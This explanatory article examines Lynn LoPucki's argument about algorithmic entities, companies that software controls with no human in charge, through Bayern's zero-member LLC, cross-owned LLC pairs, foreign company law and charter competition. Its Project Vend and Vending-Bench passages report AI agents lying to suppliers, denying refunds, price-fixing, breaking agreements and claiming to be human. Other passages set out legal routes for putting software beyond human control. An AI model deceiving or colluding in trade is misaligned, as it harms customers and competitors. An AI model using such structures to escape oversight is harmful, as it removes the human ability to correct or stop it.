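# Algorithmic entities: Lynn LoPucki's warning about companies controlled by AI

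## What is an algorithmic entity, and why did LoPucki think it dangerous?

An algorithmic entity is a company, or another body with legal rights, in which software makes the decisions and no human takes part. The term comes from Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that anyone could already create one legally, that these companies would do best in crime and terrorism, and that governments had no practical way to prevent them.

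The argument depends on the concept in company law of a legal entity, which is anyone or anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans, corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies are legal entities, but ships, animals and trees are not. Legal personhood is the status of being such an entity. It can cover little more than contracts and property, or extend to constitutional rights such as free speech. The law treats software as property rather than as a legal entity, and a program that picks a supplier binds nobody unless it acts on behalf of a person or company.

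A government creates a company by registering it and issuing its founding document, the charter, for a fee. The form that matters most here is the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, can be humans or other companies, and they normally do not have to pay its debts themselves. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out who runs the LLC and how. American law gives the people who write it a lot of freedom. They can, for instance, specify that the LLC will do whatever a particular program decides.

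### Bayern's vending machines

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University who had first studied computer science, pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that bitcoin lets a program handle money on its own behalf. Banks must verify who their customers are, so before bitcoin a program could lawfully handle money only on behalf of a person or company. Bitcoin has no such check, and any person or program that holds the private key to a balance can spend it. Bayern imagined a program that stores backup data for customers, takes payment in bitcoin and uses the proceeds to buy its own computing.

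He then applied the idea to a physical business, a network of vending machines. People have to install and refill the machines, but the software buys their labor as it buys disk space. Once it verifies that someone has stocked a machine, it pays them in bitcoin.

A program like this could trade, but it could not sign a lease or hire a lawyer in its own name. Bayern therefore proposed putting it in a zero-member LLC, whose last member has left and whose operating agreement leaves decisions to the software. Lawyers dispute whether the statutes permit this. In a later interview with his publisher, *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he mentioned a more everyday source for the idea, a colleague's upcoming pay rise. A bulk computer process would apply the rise, so possibly no human knew the new figure, yet it was legally binding.

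Bayern thought the result might be useful. Vending machines without an owner would not need to make a profit, so they could sell more cheaply, and he compared such a business to an ordinary nonprofit that needs very little supervision. LoPucki was alarmed by the proposal. He was already a critic of charter competition, in which governments compete for the fees that companies pay to register. He thought it had left governments unable to police the companies they create. Money launderers and corrupt officials were already exploiting that weakness, and Bayern had shown how software might exploit it too.

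### What counts as an algorithmic entity

LoPucki counts software as controlling an entity only if it makes the entity's decisions "without human participation". A human may have written the software but must no longer be able to modify it. The person who sets up the entity, whom LoPucki calls the initiator, chooses the software's objectives before launch and afterwards neither owns nor controls the entity.

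Most businesses that people call AI-run are not algorithmic entities. A lender that lets software approve loans is an ordinary company, because its managers can overrule or replace the software. Some nonprofit corporations have no members or shareholders, and their boards choose their own successors. LoPucki calls such a corporation autonomous because it controls itself, but it is not algorithmic if the people on its board still make the decisions. Algorithmic entities are a small subset of these autonomous entities.

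The condition about modification is harder to meet now than it looked in 2018. Many AI agents run on models that a laboratory hosts on its own computers and can alter or withdraw. If an LLC's operating agreement deferred to a hosted model, the laboratory could still modify the model even though the initiator could not, so on a strict reading the LLC would fail LoPucki's test. To pass, an initiator would need a model with downloadable weights and somewhere to run it.

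### What a company adds to software

Software can do plenty of harm without a company. LoPucki's example is a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. It can commit the crime and collect the money, but it cannot easily spend the money in the ordinary economy, because it needs an identity to lease a building, open a bank account, sue a supplier who cheats it, or order goods from Amazon. It could fake a human identity, but that takes fraud, which may be discovered at any time, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person.

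A company has a lawful identity and needs no such pretence. It can send a different employee to each meeting without seeming odd, because companies often do this. LoPucki adds that the software would in effect exercise the company's rights, including the rights to privacy, to protection against unreasonable searches and to spend money on political campaigns. It could also register more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

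The practical gain is probably smaller than the legal one. A bank has to check who its customer is, whatever form the customer takes. LoPucki answers that the entity can hire a human agent to open the account, but this again involves a person who may ask questions or talk to the police. Still, a hired agent who sees one transaction knows far less than an owner does.

LoPucki lists five motives for launching a company and then giving it away. The first is terrorism, including software with instructions for "genocide or general mayhem". The second is to benefit chosen people or causes. The entity might send its surplus to the initiator, harass the initiator's opponents or post favourable reviews. The third, which he calls impact, ranges from philanthropy to malice, and he thinks it applies particularly to people who want influence after they die. A rich man who doesn't trust charities to follow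 his instructions might leave his fortune to software that will, or use the software to manipulate his descendants in ways that inheritance law forbids. The fourth is curiosity, like that of people who wrote computer viruses for no gain. The fifth is avoiding liability, since prosecutors may struggle to prove that an initiator intended a crime that the software later chose.

Bayern had already cast doubt on that last motive. An LLC shields its members from the company's debts, he wrote, but it does not shield anyone from liability for their own wrongs, and a designer who launches an unreasonably dangerous system could be liable for negligence. A selfish developer therefore gains little from the arrangement. LoPucki's point about criminal intent still holds, because negligence is a much less serious charge than the crime itself. The other four motives don't depend on a legal advantage, and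 only a few people need to act on them.

### Can software earn its own living?

An entity that cannot pay for its computing stops running when the initiator's money runs out. LoPucki thought that AI researchers might already have solved this problem, and he cited programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. These programs were weak evidence, because games have fixed rules, while a business also has to deal with problems such as false invoices. He was more cautious about cost, noting that a computer able to run a copy of Watson, IBM's quiz program, might have cost $500,000 to $1 million. That barrier is gone, because anyone can now rent a far more capable model and pay by use.

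The first well-known trials happened to use Bayern's own example. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that evaluates AI models for safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point Claude claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Andon Labs also placed machines in the offices of other companies, seven in all, and left the business decisions to AI agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their sales at more than $14,000, before costs.

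The second phase went better. Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the shopkeeper a customer database and a web browser, let it see what it had paid for each item, and added a second AI agent as chief executive. The business spread to New York and London, and by December 2025, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them were among the changes that helped most. Humans still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and stepped in when customers got the agents into trouble. The agents were ready to sign a type of onion contract that a 1958 American law forbids, and the shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, far below California's minimum wage.

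Simulations allow longer and cleaner tests. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 led the table in late July 2026 with $11,181.87. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000. The best model finished with less than a fifth of what a skilled person might, but it still multiplied its starting money more than twentyfold, and an algorithmic entity only has to cover its costs, even if a good shopkeeper would earn more.

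That has proved difficult in a real shop. Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 to work with. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing SFGATE, reports that by September 2026 the balance had fallen to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Andon Labs also has a coffee shop in Stockholm where, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an agent called Mona handles everything from permit filings to stocking beans.

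Luna became famous in August for firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but the case was less like LoPucki's idea than the headlines suggested. Luna recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed it and carried it out, as Pandey (2026) noted in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Luna had also forgotten the policy it wrote itself, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. In December, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) still described the shop as experimental.

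None of these businesses is an algorithmic entity, because people at Andon Labs or Anthropic can step in at any time. Andon Labs wants to widen the experiment, and in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a phone, banking and a browser so they can run a whole company.

Software can make money in a simulated trade, and with human helpers it can roughly break even running an office shop. It has not yet supported itself by dealing with strangers. This matters less to LoPucki's case than he seems to have thought, because vending machine trials are poor evidence about entities that don't need to profit from trade. The millionaire in his list of motives could leave an entity enough money in a will to run at a loss for decades, and an entity that lived by extortion would not need to be good at retail.

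### Bayern's objection and LoPucki's replies

Bayern saw little to fear even if software could support itself. In a 2015 article that LoPucki quotes, he argued that software can already do a great deal, legally, with "a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person". IBM's managers, for example, could have let the company's Watson software decide everything. From outside, the result would look just like an algorithmic entity, so he argued that allowing actual algorithmic entities would add almost no danger. Bayern favoured letting people experiment before legislatures wrote rules.

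LoPucki answered that the human collaborator makes the arrangement safer, because a company without one would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy.

LoPucki claims that algorithmic entities would be ruthless because software lacks sympathy unless someone programs it in, whereas even the most unscrupulous human has limits. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) made an early objection that ordinary corporations already show much of the behaviour he feared. The objection is fair but incomplete, because corporations also employ people who leak documents and refuse orders.

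The more serious problem is that LoPucki imagined software that starts with no attitudes, whereas today's language models learn from human writing and are then trained to be helpful. The agents in Project Vend were too soft, and the AI chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the helpfulness training caused this.

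Vending-Bench, which scores only the final balance, leads some models to deceive or collude. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds but still lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used no such tactics. Testers found no deception by its successor, Opus 4.8, which joined fewer price cartels but also earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a newer Claude model that knowingly started price-fixing, which GPT-5.5 never agreed to.

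In July 2026, three AI models competed on the same simulated street and could email one another under human pseudonyms. They agreed on prices and then cheated. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts eleven broken agreements for Claude Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Anthropic had announced that same week that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

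How ruthless an algorithmic entity is therefore depends on its model and instructions, and removing the human doesn't by itself make it more or less ruthless. This weakens LoPucki's reply as a general rule. A malicious initiator could still pick a model that suits their purpose or retrain one. But such a person would also be a poor safeguard if they ran the company themselves, so in the worst cases an algorithmic entity differs less from a human-run company.

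The argument about deterrence is better, within limits. Nobody can imprison or shame software. LoPucki concludes that one cannot deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them". That qualification concedes a lot, because law mostly works on means. Laws against fraud, for example, discourage one way of getting money without trying to stop people from wanting it.

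The threat of seizing assets can deter software that pursues only money if the entity it controls is rich, but has little effect if the entity is poor. Suppose the entity holds assets worth W, a crime would bring in G, and the authorities catch it with probability p and then take everything. Crime leaves it with (1 − p)(W + G) on average and honesty leaves it with W, so crime is more profitable whenever p is less than G/(W + G). An entity with $10,000 and a chance to steal $50,000 would stay honest only if the risk of capture were above 83 per cent. If it had $1 million, a risk of 5 per cent would be enough. The same calculation applies to shutting off its computing, with future earnings counted as part of W. An entity can also keep itself poor by moving its profits elsewhere. The law can still threaten humans who own nothing with prison, but it has no equivalent threat for software.

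If the goal is a bombing, the calculation no longer applies, because the money has no further use once the job is done. The software can still be stopped physically, which doesn't require deterring it. Bayern thought courts could order the seizure of a program's cryptographic keys or have the program shut down. If the entity rents a hosted model, the laboratory can close the account. Finding the machine is the hard part because, as Bayern also noted, software that deals only in online services can hide its location fairly well.

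Bayern's objection is weakest on copying. To duplicate a company run by humans, someone must either recruit additional people they can trust, which is slow and risky, or put the same person in charge of every copy, which gives a court grounds to treat them all as one. Duplicating a company run by software takes only a new registration and a file transfer. LoPucki wrote that forming a company could take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, although the one-hour service he cites, in Delaware, cost $1,000. A copy abroad can keep operating after the original dissolves, and a court that closes one copy leaves the others untouched. Identical copies can also cooperate without making an agreement that a prosecutor could find.

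He also describes copying as a hedge. If ten jurisdictions are each 90 per cent likely to ban algorithmic entities, an entity with a copy in every one can expect to survive in one of them. That is true on average, but the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, if each government decides independently. It would be lower if governments followed one another, as they often do.

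LoPucki does not weigh two further limits. Copying the software does not copy its money, so every new entity needs its own capital or has to start earning from nothing. Copies also share faults. In Project Vend, the shopkeeper and its chief executive ran on the same underlying model, and the executive, whose job was to impose discipline, missed many of the same problems, including the one with the onion contract. Investigators who learned how to trick one copy of an algorithmic entity into revealing its accounts could try the same approach on all the others.

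## Can software lawfully control a company with no human in charge?

Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that an agreement can give legal effect to a program's output. He never argued that software is itself a legal person. Some leases already work this way. They tie the rent to a published price index, and nobody has to approve the new rent each year because both sides agreed in advance to accept the number. An LLC's operating agreement can treat a program's output the same way, as long as a court could later establish what the output was.

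In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern guessed that if you asked a hundred lawyers whether software can buy a house or file a lawsuit, all of them would probably say no. But few lawyers doubt that an LLC with a human owner can follow a program's decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether it can keep doing so after the owner leaves.

### Bayern's four steps

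Bayern described the procedure most fully in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, the hardware it runs on and any intellectual property in it to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

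The LLC still has to obey the law, and the state can regulate or dissolve it. People can also sue it, and it will lose by default if the software can't hire a lawyer. Bayern suggests putting a lawyer on retainer from the start, with authority only to respond to lawsuits.

Registering a one-owner LLC is routine today, although lawyers once regarded one-owner companies as a loophole. The operating agreement is a little less certain, because Bayern's colleague Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts which defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the agreement would at least have to specify which answer counts. Transferring the property is straightforward if the founder owns the software, but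 a founder who uses a hosted model has only an account to hand over. The main dispute is about the founder's withdrawal.

### Can an LLC exist without members?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disputed this last step in a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in his view "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He also argued that memberless LLCs can exist only for brief periods, both in New York and under the uniform act, a model statute that states can adopt. Such a gap gives heirs time to take over when a sole owner dies.

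Bayern answered the first point from the text of the New York statute. Its definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and section 701 supplies a different context. Under that section, an LLC with no members dissolves, subject to exceptions. The usual limit on going without members is 180 days, but the operating agreement can set another period, as Bayern, Burri and colleagues noted in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). Since an LLC can clearly exist for a while without members, the definition cannot determine how long.

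This reply deals with the definition but not with Scherer's point about brief periods. If a founder wrote 180 years into the agreement instead of 180 days, a judge would have to decide whether a rule about gaps between owners also covers a company that will never have another owner. The word "period" suggests a gap that ends, so Scherer's reading is the more natural one.

Bayern's argument is stronger under the uniform act. Under that act, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Scherer argued that an operating agreement could not change this, because the act doesn't expressly let agreements govern when an LLC must dissolve. Bayern replied that the act lists the rules an agreement cannot override, and the 90-day rule is not among them. The official comment to the 2013 revision supports Bayern, because it treats the dissolution rules as defaults, except those that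 let a court or the state dissolve a company.

Scherer also argued that the uniform act requires an LLC to be either member-managed or manager-managed, and that a company with neither members nor managers cannot be either. Bayern pointed out that the act's definition is circular. It defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with no members and no managers counts as member-managed. This removes the obstacle Scherer had found in the text, but it is not evidence that the drafters wanted companies like this.

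Bayern cited Virginia as evidence that legislatures had at least considered memberless companies. When he wrote in 2019, Virginia's statute expressly covered an LLC with no members when it is formed, and it set no default time limit for finding a new member after the last one left. North Carolina had dropped its requirement that an LLC have at least one initial member. Such provisions allow for shelf companies, which people register in advance and keep until someone needs one. Bayern admitted that a shelf company is different from a business run by software, but he said that most of Scherer's textual argument would rule out both. His point is a fair reply to the claim that an LLC cannot exist without members, but it is weaker support for a company that trades for decades after its only owner has left.

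Other states are stricter, so a founder would have to choose the state carefully. Nevada requires an LLC to have "one or more members" at all times after it starts business, subject to an exception in another section (FindLaw, *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.151*, 2025).

Some of Scherer's other points were weak. He took the New York statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that managers must be human, although companies have managed other companies there for decades. He also quoted a 1934 ruling that dissolution means a corporation's "utter extinction", but New York's highest court reversed that ruling the following year.

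The error about dissolution matters because a founder who lost the argument over members would not lose the company at once. A dissolved LLC enters winding up, during which it settles its affairs and can still sue and be sued. Winding up can take years, and someone who isn't a member can manage it. Bayern suggests that software could manage it too. The LLC would then exist only to finish its business, but that might be enough for a founder with a short-term aim.

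### Would a court call it absurd?

Judges sometimes refuse to read a statute literally when the result would be absurd, and Scherer expected them to do so here. Bayern thought worry about such results lay behind the technical objections. He said he would happily give up a literal reading that led to bad results, but he doubted that a court would ever face the question in the abstract.

Bayern imagines a robot that uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover who runs the company that owns it. He asks what legal wrong they have suffered and what a court could do for them. The court could hardly give the house back to the seller, who has already received the money. If the LLC ran an online storage service, the court might have millions of past transactions to undo.

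Bayern also argued that no part of the scheme is strange. Software already accepts online orders, and several legislatures have changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by code, as Reyes noted in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021). If people abuse memberless companies, Bayern thinks the law should address the abuse. Buyers of expensive property have long used ordinary LLCs to hide their identities, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason.

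The house example favours Bayern's argument because the neighbours have lost nothing. The first real case would more likely involve an unpaid creditor, a victim of fraud or a state official. These claimants would clearly have a grievance, and dissolution would be an obvious remedy because the company would have to sell its assets and pay its debts. A judge could order this without reversing any past sales. Bayern's argument is a good reason to leave completed transactions alone, but a weak reason to let the company continue to exist.

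### Two companies that own each other

LoPucki called Bayern's claim that LLCs can exist without members "questionable" under both the New York statute and the uniform act. His own argument depends on a different arrangement, which Bayern had described in a footnote to his 2015 article.

The founder forms two LLCs with identical operating agreements that defer to the software. Each LLC then admits the other as a member. When the founder withdraws from both, each is left with the other as its only member. LoPucki calls the result a "dyad".

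This cross-owned pair avoids the dispute over section 701 and the 90-day rule because neither company is ever without a member. It works because both the uniform act and Delaware's LLC statute let companies be members. Businesses often use chains of companies, but a chain normally ends with a person, whereas these two companies own each other.

Under corporation law, a company that holds shares in the corporation controlling it cannot vote those shares, because the corporation's directors could otherwise use them to keep themselves in office. Bayern found no such rule in the typical LLC statute. He added that neither LLC would need to vote anyway, because the operating agreements already put the software in charge.

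A judge who believed that every company needs a human behind it could still object that the pair obeys the words of the statute but defeats its purpose. That objection is harder to defend here than against a memberless LLC, because the pair has no missing member and faces no time limit. LoPucki concluded that software could "probably" control an LLC in all or nearly all American states, which seems about right. One willing state would be enough, because on questions of internal governance other states generally apply the law of the place where a company is registered.

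Bayern also described a way to keep human members but make them powerless. An LLC might pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, and require 990 of them to agree before anyone can make a business decision or change the operating agreement. To be safe, it could pay 20 of them a little more to vote no every time, though 11 would be enough. A member can ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked LLC, but courts rarely agree, and the members could promise in advance not to ask.

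A milder version has four members who support the project and can override the software only if they all agree. It would be easier to set up but would not produce an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense, because four people could still easily agree to take back control. The version with 1,000 members comes much closer, but 1,000 people would know the company exists and might talk about it.

Bayern's last suggestion was that a promoter could lie by registering an LLC with a false member. The lie would probably go unnoticed because operating agreements are private. That may be realistic, but it doesn't show that software can lawfully control a company.

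### BA 230 Corporation

Bayern had assumed that none of this would work for a corporation, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki disagreed. Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's founding certificate. Several scholars had read this to mean that a corporation could operate without a board.

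In 2016 LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation as a test. Its certificate provided that it would have no board and would "instead be managed by BA 230 LLC". Delaware granted the charter. LoPucki then filed the corporation's annual tax report online without naming a director, and the state accepted his payment. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as being in good standing.

The experiment showed that Delaware would register a corporation with no board and let it continue for at least a year, but not that a court would uphold the arrangement. A registry can accept a document without ruling on whether every clause in it is valid, and Delaware's rules on annual reports require most corporations to name at least one director. LoPucki noted that the statute does not specify how this applies to a corporation that has none. The manager was an LLC, not a program, and he does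 not report handing control of that LLC to software.

Scholars still disagree about the law. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, argues that a corporation's managers must be natural persons, but that companies may manage other kinds of firm. On that view, BA 230 Corporation was defective from the start, and an initiator would do better to use an LLC.

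If LoPucki is right, software could also control a pair of corporations. A parent would own all the shares of a subsidiary and issue none of its own, and each would manage the other. A few courts have treated a corporation's founder as its owner when it never issued shares, so the founder or the founder's creditors might later claim the parent. LoPucki's solution is for the founder to act through another company, which gives up any claim to the parent and then dissolves.

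He found similar openings in other American business forms. Under the model act for corporations, shareholders can agree to abolish the board, and a single shareholder that is itself a company can do this alone. Two companies run by the same software could also form a partnership.

Neither LoPucki nor Bayern cites a court ruling on a company that software controls with no human in charge. They argue from the wording of statutes and from comparisons with other unusual companies that courts have come to accept. BA 230 Corporation is the closest thing to a real attempt that either describes.

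### Company law outside the United States

LoPucki also looked at eight jurisdictions outside the United States, which he picked for their variety. For each, he reported on the common type of company that software could most easily control. His results describe the law as of 2018, when he published.

| Place and type of company | Could two companies own each other? | Which humans did the law require? |
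|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Probably, despite a weak prohibition | None |
| United Kingdom company | No | One director |
| China LLC | Yes | One director and one supervisor |
| Germany GmbH | Yes | One director |
| Japan LLC | Yes | One representative |
| India limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners |
| Switzerland LLC | No | One managing director |

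All eight required a company to have members or shareholders from formation onward, which rules out Bayern's zero-member LLC. But LoPucki found that all eight allowed the owner to be another company, so versions of the cross-owned pair remained possible in most of them. Where the law banned mutual ownership, he suggested running the circle of ownership through several countries or putting an ownerless foreign company at the top. Most recorded shareholders' names, which would make a circle easier to spot.

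German scholars had debated memberless companies for a century before the question of software control arose. A GmbH, the German equivalent of an LLC, can lose its only member by accident, for example when the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. In 1915 the jurist Max Hachenburg argued that such a company could continue indefinitely. According to Bayern and colleagues, most German lawyers now think it can survive only for a transitional period before it dissolves, partly because a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. That argument is much weaker if software can make them. Bayern and colleagues also wrote that the sole member of a GmbH must be human, which contradicts LoPucki's survey. LoPucki seems to be right, since other companies commonly own GmbHs outright.

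The requirement for human managers is a bigger obstacle. In five of the eight places (China, Germany, India, Japan and Switzerland), a company that controlled another had to appoint humans to act for it. LoPucki thought this mattered only in Switzerland and China. Swiss managing directors cannot delegate their duty to run the company, and a Chinese supervisor checks the company's finances and serves a three-year term. In the other three, humans seemed to be required mainly so that the authorities had someone to hold responsible. India's designated partners, for instance, file the documents and are liable for the penalties.

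An initiator could fill these posts with professional nominee directors, who lend their names to companies. The law almost everywhere requires directors to act in the company's interests, but in practice many nominees just follow the owner's instructions. Their contracts usually let the owner dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. LoPucki cites press reports of two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships.

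LoPucki still counts a company with a nominee director as an algorithmic entity, because the nominee has neither the right nor the ability to control the software. This stretches his definition, since nominees have to sign documents, can refuse to sign them, and may go to prison for what they sign. Such a company looks more like Bayern's software with a willing human collaborator.

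## Why would competition between governments defeat regulation and liability?

A founder who finds Swiss or Chinese company law too strict can register the company somewhere else. LoPucki thought this freedom would defeat any government that tried to ban algorithmic entities. His argument starts from three principles:

1. A company can register anywhere, regardless of where it does business.
2. A company registered in one place can do business almost anywhere else.
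3. Wherever it does business, it stays under the company law of the place where it registered.

The third principle is a broad version of the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that a company's internal governance follows the law of the place where it is registered. A 1999 European Court of Justice case shows how far these principles can go. Centros was registered in the United Kingdom but did no business there and wanted to operate only in Denmark. Registering in the United Kingdom spared it Denmark's stricter rules on minimum capital, and the Danish authorities refused to register its branch. The court ruled that they could not refuse.

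LoPucki estimated that hundreds of governments compete to sell registrations in a market worth billions of dollars a year. Registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A government that adds a restriction loses fees from customers who dislike it and gains little control over them, because they can still trade in its territory under another government's charter. LoPucki concluded that the government with the fewest restrictions wins. In a companion article, *Corporate Charter Competition* (2018), he argued that the competition serves to deregulate companies and to keep voters from reversing this.

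The stronger of the argument's two claims is that one permissive government is enough to defeat regulation and liability, because anyone can register a company there. This would hold even if most governments had no interest in the fees. The other claim, that competition pushes governments in general towards having no rules, is much weaker. LoPucki's own survey is evidence against it, since most of the eight jurisdictions still required a human in some official role.

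### Romano's defence of the competition

Most American scholars of company law viewed this competition more favorably. In 1993 Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called it "the genius of American corporate law". She argued that states which earn money from registrations respond to what investors want. If a state let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in its companies, and managers who needed capital would register their companies elsewhere. A small state also responds faster than a national government, for which the fees are trivial.

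Her defence assumes that the people affected have chosen to take part. Investors can read the rules before they buy shares, but people the company defrauds or injures have no such choice. Defenders of the competition usually answer that registration law governs only internal affairs, meaning relations among the company, its managers and its shareholders. LoPucki showed that it also determines who may set up a company, whether humans must help run it and what the founders must tell the state. It can also determine whether an accident victim may recover money from the company's owner.

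LoPucki is right about this, and Romano's argument has another gap when applied to algorithmic entities. The discipline she describes comes from investors, so it has no effect on a company that never sells shares, for example because a dead man's fortune funds it.

LoPucki's prediction that the competition will end in no regulation at all is harder to defend. Jonathan Macey, another law professor, has pointed out that one seller, Delaware, dominates the market, unlike in textbook competition. Companies also pay Delaware for its specialist court and its large body of past rulings, not only for an absence of rules.

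A recent contest between Delaware, Nevada and Texas supports both sides. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package of about $56 billion at Tesla, and Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June. Other companies left for Texas or Nevada. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. Texas then allowed its listed companies to stop investors with less than 3 per cent of the shares from suing on the company's behalf.

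Delaware relaxed its rules only 14 months after the Tesla ruling, much as LoPucki's theory predicts. But the states were competing over how easily shareholders can sue the people in charge, which is irrelevant to a company without shareholders. The episode is good evidence that competition weakens rules when large customers threaten to leave. Companies without humans have not yet brought any state noticeable revenue, so it is poor evidence that states will compete for them.

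### How companies change jurisdiction

An existing company can also change the law that governs it. It can generally do this by selling its assets to a new company in another jurisdiction and dissolving, by merging into a company there, or by filing to convert into one. Its offices, staff and equipment can stay where they are. Delaware treats a foreign corporation that converts into a Delaware one as the same legal entity, so the business doesn't have to wind up first. Delaware and Nevada also let a company from outside the United States exist under their law and its home law at the same time. LoPucki noted that this would let an algorithmic entity leave quickly if its home government turned hostile.

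LoPucki checked whether the eight jurisdictions he had surveyed let companies move in and out. Six allowed both by at least one method, while China and Japan allowed neither. He took this as a sign that most of the world permits such moves, but he had chosen the eight for their variety, so they cannot show how common such permission is. He counted Ras Al Khaimah among the six only because its rules did not address the subject, from which he inferred that companies there could sell their assets abroad.

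Some of these rules have since become stricter. The United Kingdom left the European Union's scheme for cross-border mergers at the end of 2020. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to block a merger or conversion within the EU if its purpose is abusive or fraudulent. Moving can also trigger taxes, and some contracts and licences are hard to transfer.

These obstacles matter most to an established business with property and long-term contracts, since a company that consists of a program and a bitcoin balance has much less to transfer. Romano observed that no American rule of company law is truly mandatory unless all fifty states and the District of Columbia adopt it, because companies can move to a jurisdiction that hasn't. LoPucki applied the same reasoning worldwide and concluded that a ban would fail until nearly every jurisdiction had one.

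### Ten bans and one holdout

In LoPucki's example, an algorithmic entity has copies in ten jurisdictions, each of which is 90 per cent likely to ban them. The chance that all ten adopt a ban depends on how much the governments influence one another.

| How the ten governments decide | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| All ban or none do | 1 | 10% |
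| Each decides independently | 1 | 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65% |
| Exactly one always refuses | 1 | 100% |

In the first case, all ten copies survive one time in ten, and otherwise none do. Charter competition pushes governments towards the last case. Each new ban sends more customers to the places that still allow algorithmic entities, so the last holdout has the most to gain from refusing. Even if 200 governments decided independently and each was 99 per cent likely to pass a ban, the chance of at least one holdout would be about 87 per cent.

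International pressure works in the opposite direction. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had 37 members when LoPucki wrote. They had agreed that authorities should be able to find out who owns and controls a company. The United States was a member, yet in 2016 the task force rated American measures against the misuse of companies inadequate. If a government this closely involved does not comply, all 200 governments are unlikely to act together.

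### What can liability still reach?

Other governments can still act against a company chartered by a holdout government. LoPucki accepted that a government can seize any assets the company has in its territory and stop it from operating there. An American state may also set conditions that a company from elsewhere must meet before doing business in the state, as long as they don't interfere with interstate commerce.

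Governments seldom use these powers to challenge how a foreign company is run. American states mostly ask it to identify itself, name someone who can accept court papers, and pay a fee. California applies some of its own company law to businesses based mainly in the state, but those rules concern matters such as shareholder meetings. Only the government that registered a company can dissolve it.

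Seizing a company's assets does little for victims if the company owns little. Suppose its delivery robot injures a pedestrian and a court awards $2 million. If the company owns $50,000, the pedestrian can collect at most that much from it. The result would usually be the same if a human owned the company, because limited liability protects owners. Most of this gap therefore already exists with any small company that has too little money or insurance.

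Courts sometimes disregard a company and make its owner pay, for example when the owner has drained it of money. Prosecutors can also charge a human controller who ordered a crime. An algorithmic entity has no human controller to sue or imprison. Its initiator has given up control, although a court might still find that launching the entity was negligent. Hired workers are liable only for their own actions.

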